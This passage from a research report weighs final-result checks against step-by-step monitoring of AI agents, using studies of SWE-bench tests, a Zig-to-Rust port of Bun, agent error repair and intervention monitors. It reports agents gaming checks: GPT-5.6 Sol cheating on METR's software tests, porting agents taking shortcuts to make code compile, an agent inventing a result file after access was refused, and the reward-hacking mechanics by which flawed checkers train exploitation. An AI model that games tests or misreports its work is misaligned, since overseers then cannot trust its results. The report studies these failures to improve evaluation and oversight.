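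For final checks, the more important limit is the assumption that the recorded total equals the sum of the true step rewards. A harmful step lowers that total by definition, but a real grader that sees only the end state may miss the harm. A grader that consistently passes a certain kind of wrong result, as incomplete tests do in coding, will teach the wrong rewards however many runs it grades. The theorem therefore assumes premises 1 and 4 and can't be evidence for them. It also doesn't cover undoing damage from the runs that supplied the data.

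### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Wu and colleagues estimated how much faulty reasoning an answer check lets through in practice. They examined a widely used training dataset of solutions by a DeepSeek model, which its makers had checked only by final answer. Their verifier read each of 674,000 mathematics entries eight times and flagged those in which it reported an error at least six times. It flagged 53,700. Human experts reviewed 50 problems and upheld 88% of the verifier's judgments, which gives

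53.7/674 × 88% = 7.0%

Of the 44 upheld cases, 24 had errors in logic, in 19 the model had altered the problem or added false conditions, and one wasn't a mathematics problem. With only 50 cases reviewed, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 6.1% to 7.5%. Wu and colleagues describe their estimate of 7.0% as a minimum, since their verifier will also have missed some errors.

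How often a right answer comes with faulty reasoning depends heavily on the problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an earlier manual analysis of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When OpenAI's o1 reached the right final answer, its full solution was correct only 12.5% of the time, and for DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 0%. Both models are now old. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested GPT-5 and o4-mini on questions chosen because a weaker model had reached the right answer only through bad reasoning. It found faulty reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Neither result gives a rate for ordinary use.

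Grading the steps can also miss errors. In a test from *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), a model grader given the strictest instructions caught 108 of 140 faulty proofs. Graders still have to read a proof's steps, because the reasoning is the whole product. Work on step graders for proofs therefore continues, and *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

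### What carries over to agents

As a general rule, Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success is available, and process feedback otherwise. School mathematics nearly meets that condition because it has answer keys, a written derivation changes nothing in the world, and bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues expected the last of these not to hold in other fields, where bad behavior can improve the measured result, as when a system manipulates users into reporting higher satisfaction. The success of answer-only rewards in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that agents need only a final check.

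DeepSeek's experience is also weak evidence against monitoring deployed agents. Reward hacking arises because training keeps adjusting a model towards whatever its grader scores highly, and a monitor that plays no part in training doesn't have this effect. The other two objections apply differently when the steps are actions. Tool calls make an agent's steps easy to tell apart, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is often unclear and has to be estimated from what eventually happens. In mathematics, researchers estimate this by having a model finish the same partial solution many times. Repeating part of an agent's run also depends on premise 5.

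The finding that answer checks miss faulty reasoning does carry over to agents when someone will rely on the reasoning. Suppose the airline's agent misreads a fare rule but still reaches the correct refund of $200. Checking the amount is enough to pay this traveller, but not if the agent also sends an explanation the traveller will use when booking again, or if staff copy its reading of the rule into their guide for later cases.

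## Coding with tests: when passing is enough and when it is not

Premise 1, that someone can check the result reliably and with little effort, is most likely to hold in software. Programmers were writing automated tests long before they had agents, and running a test takes no judgment. The value of a pass depends on what the tests cover and on whether the agent was trying to solve the problem or only to pass the tests.

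### How a test suite grades a patch

SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an *issue*, a bug report or a request for a change, that the project's developers have already resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the developers' fix. It delivers a *patch*, meaning a set of edits to the code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that then decide the result:

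- Tests that fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the issue. These show whether the patch does its job.
- Tests that pass both before and after the fix. These show whether the patch has broken anything else.

A patch has to pass every test in both sets. The agent doesn't see the tests, and only the final patch is graded, so an agent that found the bug at once gets the same score as one that tried six wrong fixes first. The airline equivalent would be one check that the new booking exists and another that nobody else's booking has changed.

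Much of the research uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from 1,699 candidates in 2024. Three software engineers checked each candidate for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

### A favourable case: moving Bun to Rust

Tests work especially well when the goal is to reproduce what an existing program does. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using agents to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and a long history of memory bugs, many of which Rust's compiler would reject. The translation took 11 days in May 2026 and about 50 agent workflows, with up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude model working at once. It cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

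Sumner isn't a neutral source, since he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But the Rust version of Bun is in use. Sumner reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of this in his own installation.

The existing tests made the project possible. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, there were 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million assertions. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were actually running. The agents did not skip or delete any tests.

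The tests also guided the work before that point. Agents used the failing tests as a to-do list, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Premise 2 relies on this kind of feedback, where agents also use the final check to recover from their own mistakes.

Sumner used several other checks too:

| Check | When | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewer agents for each change | Before the agents committed the change | Memory errors in code that compiled without complaint |
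| Rust's compiler | After the agents had translated the files | About 16,000 errors |
| Sumner reading the agents' output | Throughout | Agents overwriting each other's work or taking shortcuts to make code compile |
| Automated tests of Bun's parsers with generated inputs | After the merge | Bugs that led to around 15 proposed fixes |

The port is therefore good evidence that a large test suite can establish most of what matters about a program, but it gives little support for checking only at the end. Sumner didn't try the port without the reviewers, so nobody knows how much they contributed. Each reviewer saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, so the review was a final check on the translation of a file but a step check on the port as a whole. Dividing a long task into pieces with checkable results gives an operator some of the benefits of both kinds of check.

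Even after passing every test in this suite, the new version turned out to have 19 known regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did. In one, an agent had left a placeholder value in the code that keeps track of file names. This cut the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Sumner treated a full pass as enough to merge the code but not to release it.

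A port is unusually easy to verify with tests, because the new program should do what the old one did and the old tests already cover much of that behavior. But most requests to a coding agent are for changes, and the existing tests don't specify the new behavior.

### Patches that pass and are wrong

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, March 2025) examined 877 patches that three agents had written and that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified.

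The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers edited when they made their own fix. When Wang and colleagues also ran the rest of each project's tests, they found that 7.8% of the passing patches had broken something. They then used their tool PatchDiff to look for errors that none of the developers' tests would catch. It gives a language model the agent's patch and the developers' fix and asks it for tests that one passes and the other fails. PatchDiff found a difference in behavior for 29.6% of the passing patches.

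A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify what the program should do. They extrapolated from the 22, added the wrong patches that only the full test suite had exposed, and estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If every undecided patch were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%.

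One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With a certain option switched off, creating a point in the plane raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when the coordinates were real. The developers fixed the faulty check, while the agent's patch skipped it whenever the option was off. That removed the error and passed the tests, but it also let SymPy accept points with imaginary coordinates.

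Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a larger sample of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. They distinguish two weaknesses in a test suite. In a *coverage gap*, no test runs the code that the patch affects. In a *semantic blind spot*, the tests run that code but don't check the behavior that is wrong.

To close coverage gaps, their method uses a program to find the lines that depend on the edited ones, and GPT-5 writes tests for any of those lines that no test reaches. To find blind spots, GPT-5 writes subtly faulty versions of the developers' fix. If a faulty version passes all the tests, GPT-5 writes a new test to catch it.

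The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the passing patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. GPT-5's first attempt at extra tests exposed at least one bad patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Closing coverage gaps raised this to 198, and looking for blind spots raised it to 251. A test suite that runs every relevant line can therefore still be poor at detecting bad patches.

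In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the issue asked for a new way of passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test ran the edited line, but only with a text password. Patches from 25 agents passed without converting the password to text, so they would fail for anyone whose password was stored as a number.

Some would call that a harsh reason to reject a patch, since Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. They also found that their new tests for 53 tasks unfairly demanded details specific to the developers' fix, and they corrected those tests. Excluding these tasks lowers the share of rejected patches from 19.8% to 15.2%. Wang and colleagues' figure was 11%, and the difference is probably due partly to different agents and partly to different views of what a patch must handle. Many issues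 don't meet Wei's first condition for an easily verified task, which is that people agree on what a good solution is.

The share of passing patches that are wrong also understates how often the tests miss an error. If the strengthened tests are right, the leading agent got 37.8% of the tasks wrong, and the original tests accepted wrong patches on 16.6% of the tasks, so they missed 44% of the agent's errors. Its score looked respectable mainly because it solved most of the tasks correctly.

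Project maintainers apply an even stricter standard. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing patches that agents wrote between mid-2024 and late 2025. That estimate already adjusts for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions, and many of the rejections were for code that didn't work properly, not for poor style. METR cautions that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human contributor would. The figure therefore measures how often passing patches are acceptable without feedback, and agents that could revise their work might do considerably better.

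### Tests that reject good patches

Test suites can also reject working code. Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them, which OpenAI summarises as tests that reject working solutions.

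In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't give. In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests call a new function by a name that isn't in the description, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the agent to add. In one SymPy task, the developers had fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the agent receives a description of only one.

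OpenAI picked tasks that its model had struggled with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, even if the other 362 have no flaws. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates in an undated analysis that only 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed, partly because project maintainers had accepted the original fixes. Their acceptance suggests that the fixes are good, but a good fix can come with tests that are unfair to other solutions.

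False alarms of this kind are hard to overcome by retrying. If the tests require a particular name, each new attempt fails for the same reason unless the agent guesses the name or already knows it. Some models did seem to know such details. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in a separate test every model could reproduce parts of the benchmark's problems or solutions, which had evidently been in its training data. This does no harm to someone who only wants a working patch, but it means that a pass on the benchmark may reflect memory instead of skill.

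OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with the same kind of tests, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Software agents, with a researcher making the final decision, counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). A separate audit of the whole benchmark, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

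A broken task can pass wrong code as well as fail correct code. The human reviewers chose tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. By their count, only 65.9% of tasks are sound, but the best models pass 80.3% of the public tasks, so at least 14% of all tasks must be both broken and passed. Lax tests would explain some of these passes, lucky guesses would explain others, and copying may explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions.

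Both kinds of error arise because a developer who fixes a bug writes tests to confirm that particular fix. A good patch that works differently may fail those tests, and a bad patch may pass them if it goes wrong in a way the developer never considered.

### When an agent aims at the check

In most of these examples, the agent made a mistake that the tests happened to miss. An agent may also try to pass the tests whether or not it solves the problem. METR encountered this in June 2026 when it tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same agent software.

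METR normally counts a run that cheats as a failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR considers neither figure reliable. The higher figure is also far outside the range of the measurements, because the longest tasks take people about a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A cheating run and an honest one can both pass the same tests, so the test results alone can't show which passes should count toward the estimate.

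The worked calculation treated the false-pass rate b as a fixed property of the check. That is reasonable when the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the check's weak points. If the agent looks for those weak points, b also depends on the agent, and a rate measured with one agent can be much too low for another.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automated checkers, most of them concerned with training. In one study, an attacker searched for patches that were known to be wrong but still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, and for 18.4% when limited to a single attempt. These figures measure how often the tests can be exploited, which an ordinary agent may not try to do. Suppose the airline's check accepts 5% of wrong results from an honest agent and 28.5% from one that tries to exploit the check. At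 the earlier settings, the share of accepted results that are wrong would rise from 1.7% to 9.1%.

Training makes the distinction sharper. Let a be the false-alarm rate and b the false-pass rate, as before. If a pass earns a reward of 1, right answers earn 1 − a on average and wrong answers earn b. The difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

Training methods such as DeepSeek's compare each answer with the others in its group, so they depend on J, the difference between how often right and wrong answers are rewarded. If random errors affect 40% of both right and wrong answers, J is 0.2, and the reward still favours right answers, but much more weakly. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and the model still went from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. When they flipped 50%, which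 makes J 0, the model learned nothing.

If the check makes a systematic error and always accepts one kind of wrong answer, then b is 1 for that kind and J is −a. The model is rewarded at least as much for the wrong answer as for a right one, and the wrong answer is often easier to produce. Even if such answers are rare at the start, training will make them more common. In an arithmetic experiment, researchers deliberately gave a checker this type of error. After training, 0.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the faulty checker accepted the wrong answers only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit the error.

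This is why Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error matters more than how often it occurs. In one study of short programming problems, leaky tests inflated the reward during training but left the model's real ability unchanged, and the problem didn't grow. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of checkers for agents on long tasks, so the evidence on how such errors would affect a coding agent is indirect.

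### Can better tests save the final check?

A defender of final checks can accept all this and reply that developers need better tests. Developers can keep the tests hidden, add more of them or have a model generate them, all without checking the agent's steps.

There is good reason to respond to weak tests by strengthening the final check. In Wang and colleagues' study, running the rest of each project's existing tests showed that 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. Yu and colleagues spent $4.98 for each task on which their tests caught a bad patch. In a study of tool-using agents that Gupta and Joshi describe, making the graders harder to fool cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents succeeded at their tasks as often as before. Code review can also serve as a final check. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed finished patches and caught errors that the tests had missed.

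Hiding the tests from an agent does not ensure that a passing patch is correct. The SWE-bench tests were hidden in all of these patch studies, and wrong patches still passed. Hiding the tests also caused the false alarms over unstated names and extra features, which agents could have avoided if they had seen the tests. And Bun's agents would have lost the feedback they worked from if all the tests had been hidden. A developer can instead show the agent some tests for feedback and hold back others as a check that it can't easily aim at. But the held-back tests won't stay hidden for long if the developer publishes them or uses them repeatedly in training.

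Generated tests can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which tests written by a language model for repaired code were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the correct fix. Yu and colleagues got better results, but they inspected all 500 tasks by hand to find the 53 with unfair tests. Their results also come from patches that agents had already written. An agent trained against the strengthened tests might still find weaknesses in them.

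The larger obstacle is that PatchDiff and SWE-ABS both use the developers' own fix to decide which behavior is right, and SWE-ABS discards any new test that the fix doesn't pass. Such a fix is available for every task when someone scores or trains agents on old issues, but usually not when someone asks an agent to repair a live program. Bun was an exception, because the Rust version's behavior could be checked against the Zig version's. Without a reference, a model can still write extra tests from the description, but if the description is vague, the tests may be based on the same misunderstanding as the agent's fix.

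Better tests also can't show how an agent passed them. This matters a great deal for benchmark scores, as METR's two figures show, and in training it determines which habits the reward reinforces. Finding out requires a trace audit, so the defender is right that step checks aren't strictly necessary, but grading the end state alone isn't enough.

Step checks can still save work. When Bun's agents began taking shortcuts to make the code compile, Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and the shortcuts stopped within a few hours. The test suite would probably have exposed them too, but it couldn't run until the program compiled, and by then the agents would have written much more code on top of them.

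## Desktop and web tasks: how often agents repair their own errors

Bun's agents worked from compiler errors and failing tests. An agent that operates a spreadsheet or an airline's website often gets only a new screen after each action and has to notice any error itself. This makes desktop and web tasks a good test of premise 2, that agents repair many of their own mid-run errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 marked errors in 1,259 traces of agents working without outside help.

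### What counted as an error and a repair

Most of the traces (986) come from tasks in desktop applications and browsers. The agents on these tasks used screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, and ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5. The other 273 come from an agent called SeeAct, which attempted web tasks with GPT-5.

Duan and colleagues define an error as an incorrect state that may lead to failure. This covers misread instructions, wrong tool calls, unsupported assumptions and repeated actions that make no progress. For each error, they recorded when it began, when the agent visibly recognised it, and when the agent repaired it. They wrote a criterion for each repair, such as the page or field being in the right state again, and looked for the first step that met it. Going back or finding another valid route counted as a repair, even if the agent didn't finish the task.

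In one trace, an agent looking up a flight on Delta's website selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, then typed "SEA", the code for Seattle's airport, at step 4. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened Delta's site to resume the search at step 8, five steps after the error began.

Two language models annotated the traces independently, and three researchers then checked every annotation. Where the models disagreed, the researchers reread the whole trace and settled the labels by discussion. The researchers could see the models' labels as they worked, so their judgments weren't fully independent.

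One counting rule makes agents look better than they are. Several failed attempts to fix an error count as one error, but a mistake that returns after a repair counts as a new one. An agent that keeps making and fixing the same mistake therefore adds several repairs to the total.

### How often and how fast

Agents repaired 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The last column of the table shows unrepaired errors per run.

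| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

The gap between desktop and web tasks may have little to do with the web itself. The web runs used a different agent and model. Their traces also had no screenshots, so the annotators could confirm a repair only from text feedback and details of the page elements the agent had selected. They may have missed some repairs and errors.

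The comparison between the two Claude models is more reliable. On tasks where all three desktop models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors and Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 43.8%, so easier tasks don't explain the difference. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5's advantage came more from making fewer errors than from repairing a larger share. Kimi K2.5 repaired a smaller share than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer unrepaired errors per run. The repair rate, which people usually cite for premise 2, is therefore a poor guide to how many errors are left for a final check to catch.

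The earlier calculation assumed that agents repair half of their errors, which is close to the desktop figure. With the web figure, a 50-step run at 99% accuracy per step would succeed 71.4% of the time instead of 77.8%.

The median repair took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps respectively. Agents typically recognised an error about one step after it began, but the time they then needed to correct it varied much more. These figures leave out errors that agents never repaired, so they don't show how long an agent may keep trying without success.

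### Repairs and finished tasks

Fixing an error is useful to the operator only if the task gets done. Duan and colleagues compared completion rates in 727 runs that contained at least one error:

| Errors the agent repaired | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

Runs in which the agent repaired every error were completed about three times as often, but this is a correlation. Easy tasks and strong models make both repair and completion more likely. The "some" group also contains only runs with two or more errors, which probably had harder tasks. Failure can also cause the lack of repair, as when an agent reaches its step limit before it can fix its last mistake.

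It is still plausible that unrepaired errors caused the low figure for partial repair, because one serious error is enough to spoil a result. The airline's agent might correct a badly formatted date, close a pop-up and repeat a search that timed out, and still book a flight for the 19th. If a run contains three errors that would each ruin the result, and the agent has a 54.8% chance of repairing each one, it repairs all three only 16.5% of the time. Some errors are less serious, since a fifth of the runs without any repairs succeeded. Even when the agent repaired every marked error, 40% of the runs failed, because an agent can restore a page and still not find the cheapest fare.

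Duan and colleagues also found that once an agent had repaired one error in a run, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of other types. They suggest that agents learn from their repairs, but selection could also explain the difference, because an agent that has repaired one type of error has already shown that it can handle that type.

### Should a checker wait or step in?

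If an agent is likely to fix an error within two steps, a checker that interrupts it may only hinder it. Duan and colleagues therefore built ReCoF, a program that predicts, when an agent makes an error, whether the agent will repair it. ReCoF receives the goal and up to five recent steps, ending with the one that contains the error. It combines the predictions of classifiers trained on past errors with a language model's prediction.

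ReCoF's *macro-F1* was between 73.0% and 74.2% for the three desktop models. This measure starts from precision P, the share of predictions of "won't repair" that prove right, and recall R, the share of all unrepaired errors that the program identifies. They combine into

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The same calculation for repaired errors gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Macro-F1 penalises a program that always predicts the more common outcome. The published rates imply that the test for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 120 errors, of which the agent repaired 67. Always predicting "will repair" would be right 55.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be 35.8%, because it would identify none of the 53 errors the agent left unrepaired.

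ReCoF identified about 40 of the 53 errors that agents did not repair, but it also wrongly predicted no repair for about 18 of the 67 that they did. About three in ten of its warnings were unnecessary. A real checker would do worse because it would have to find the errors itself, while ReCoF was given their locations. Even the best frontier model in Rahman and colleagues' tests missed the first mistake in most runs.

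Duan and colleagues didn't carry out any interventions, so their results can't show whether acting on these warnings would help. An error that the agent won't repair alone may also survive outside advice, and the advice may disrupt a repair already under way. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, the study of early interventions cited under premise 3, give a formula for the net change in the success rate:

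p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d), where p is the share of runs that would fail without help, r is the share of those that intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time, with r at about 12% and d at about 56%. Its failure rate was just above the resulting 82% threshold, so the formula predicted a small gain. In the full test, one form of intervention raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

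On question-answering tasks, where agents succeeded far more often, interventions triggered by the same monitor cut one model's success rate by about 26 percentage points. Yet on average the monitor ranked a failing run above a successful one 94% of the time.

A rough calculation applies the same reasoning to single errors. Intervening at all 120 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's test errors would give a net gain only if r were more than 1.26 times d. Intervening only where ReCoF predicts no repair lowers that threshold to 0.45 times d. Prediction therefore makes intervention worthwhile for more values of r and d, but not for the rates from the household pilot, at which the selected interventions would fix about 5 errors and spoil about 10 repairs.

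In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how often an extra look at its surroundings rescued or spoiled an agent's run. They continued the same run twice from the same point, and the agent took the extra look in one continuation. Across 106 household tasks, the extra look rescued 2 runs and spoiled 6 when the agent's information was correct. When the information was out of date, it rescued 17 and spoiled 10.

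Xiao and colleagues then trained a program to predict a run's outcome with and without the extra look. Using it to decide when to intervene raised success from 70.33% to 73.33% over 300 test runs. The interventions rescued 11 runs and harmed 2. A simpler program that only detected faulty information raised success by 2 percentage points when it intervened about as often, and the difference could be due to chance.

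Since most successful repairs are quick, a checker can also wait two or three steps and look again. Waiting does little harm if the agent is filling in a search form, but it is a bad idea if the next step is a payment.

### Outside correction in practice

Meta has tested a checker of this kind on coding agents that its own engineers use. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads the trace at regular intervals while the agent keeps working. When it finds a loop, an ignored instruction or repeated tool failures, it inserts advice into the agent's conversation.

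A language model judged that agents recovered in 90.9% of conversations with one intervention and 79.1% of those with several. Recovery meant that the problem didn't return in the next 15 steps and the agent made clear progress. But many agents might have recovered without help, and Nanda and colleagues noticed that late advice was sometimes redundant for this reason.

They also ran a randomised comparison for 15 days, with the system switched on for half of the traffic. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. Sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. The average differences are small partly because most sessions had nothing to correct, but they are still better evidence of what the system adds than the recovery rates are.

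Researchers at Meta also read a sample of the traces to see why advice worked or failed. In 39% of the recoveries, the agent broke out of a loop, and in 26% it received a reminder of the original task with an updated plan. In the rest, the advice supplied the right tool arguments or kept the agent from doing more than the user had asked. Agents ignored the advice in 37% of the failures and stopped too early in 22%, while faults in the editor or tools accounted for 19%. Advice seems most useful when the agent has lost track of its task and has a workable way forward.

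### What makes repair possible

An agent's chance of repairing an error also depends on what its tools return. *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) examined 96 runs in which coding agents turned design files into working websites. The agents repaired 415 of 590 errors, or 70.3%. They repaired 30 of 33 syntax errors, 6 of 7 type errors and all 11 build errors, which compilers and similar tools report precisely. They repaired 66.3% of failed tool calls but only 1 of 6 configuration errors, whose messages were ambiguous.

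The overall rate is higher than ReInBench's partly because Gupta and Chandwani's categories are mostly failures that a tool reports, while Duan and colleagues also count misread instructions and unsupported assumptions.

Gupta and Chandwani credit structured feedback for the repairs. In their setup, a preview tool could automatically check for crashes, blank pages and broken links, then return a diagnosis and the next action to take. But OpenAI's Codex, which didn't have these automatic checks, repaired 74.0% of its errors, more than Claude Code (71.1%) and Gemini CLI (63.6%), which did. So the runs don't show that the added checks caused the repairs. The pattern by error type is suggestive, but there were only six configuration errors, and such errors may be harder to fix.

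Gemini CLI had the lowest repair rate, but it published a working build in all 30 of its runs. Codex did so in 21 of 34. Among these three systems, a higher repair rate didn't mean more runs ended with a usable result.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested feedback more directly in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. They gave 13 open models the same errors in different forms and looked at what each model did next. The right response was to repeat the call after a dropped connection, correct it after a missing value, and stop and tell the user after a refusal of access.

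When the message about a temporary failure appeared in the tool's output, where agents normally see it, five of the first six models retried the failed call in at most 37% of cases. When Woo and colleagues deleted the failed call from the conversation and put the same error in a note attached to the user's message, those five almost always responded correctly to both temporary and correctable errors.

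Deleting the failed call made Llama models much less likely to stop after unrecoverable errors. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of these errors in the normal format, but after only 2% when the note, which included advice to stop, replaced the failed call. Keeping the failed call in the conversation and adding the same note as a new user message raised the rate to 100%.

Woo and colleagues then tested that last format on complete tasks. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with tools designed to fail, the format raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark, which scored the final state of longer tasks. A better response to one error may not be enough to change the outcome of a long task.

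They also asked a coding agent to fetch data and write a result file, but had the data service refuse access. With ordinary error messages, the agent wrote a file anyway in 5 of 12 runs, and because it had no data, it must have invented the contents. With the new format, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. A final check that looked only for a result file would have passed the 5 runs with invented contents.

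Woo and colleagues warn against telling agents to retry after every temporary failure. If an airline's booking tool times out after taking the payment, repeating the call may charge the traveller twice.

### Feedback as a free step check

An operator who adds only a final check usually still gets many checks along the way. The booking tool rejects a badly formatted date, the compiler rejects faulty code, and the screen shows "SEA" in the address bar. Each is in effect a step check, and it adds almost no work because the agent has to read the tool's response anyway.

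This also limits the evidence for premise 2. A repair rate depends on the agent's tools as well as the agent, so an airline can't assume that its agent will repair 54.8% of errors if its booking system gives worse feedback than the software in ReInBench. Clearer error messages may help such an agent more than a separate monitor would, and at a lower cost.

Even good tools check only what their designers built them to check, so the airline's booking tool will still accept the 19th. It could return the booked date in plain words so that the agent can check it against the request again. But if the agent has misread the request, the date will look right to it, and only a check against the traveller's own words will catch the error.

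## Terminal tasks: errors that stay hidden until the run is lost

Many command-line programs print nothing when they succeed, so when a command fails without an error message, an agent may assume that it worked. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces how such mistakes develop in 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The benchmark's tests examine only the final state of the machine, so intermediate actions earn no credit.

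The runs cover 89 tasks, seven models and three agent programs. Agents failed 1,184 runs, or 66%. Success rates for the 21 combinations of model and program ranged from 19% to 45%. Several of the models date from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Three moments in a failed run

For each failed run, a language model drafted labels, and two people then read the whole trace and settled them. They marked three moments:

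| Moment | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that, in hindsight, determined the failure | 7 |
| Lock-in | The point after which the annotators saw no correct recovery | About 12 |
| First visible sign | The first observable evidence that something was wrong | About 16 |

The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

The first two medians are five steps apart, yet the median time from decisive error to lock-in was only one step. Both figures can be right because the middle run on one measure may not be the middle run on another. Suppose three runs have their decisive errors at steps 2, 7 and 12 and lock in at steps 14, 8 and 12. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12, but the gaps are 12, 1 and 0 steps, so the median gap is 1 step.

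The figure for the first visible sign also covers fewer runs, because it leaves out failed runs that never showed one. By another count in the study, 28% of failed runs received no error signal.

The time left to rescue a run varied widely. In 39% of failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the decisive error. In 44%, at least three steps separated the two, and in 239 runs (20%), more than ten did.

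### The wrong folder

In one run, GPT-5 had to find a code repository, move into its folder and build a website there. At step 2 it ran a command that should have located the repository and moved into its folder with `cd`. The move failed without an error message, and since a successful `cd` prints nothing either, the agent assumed it was in the right folder.

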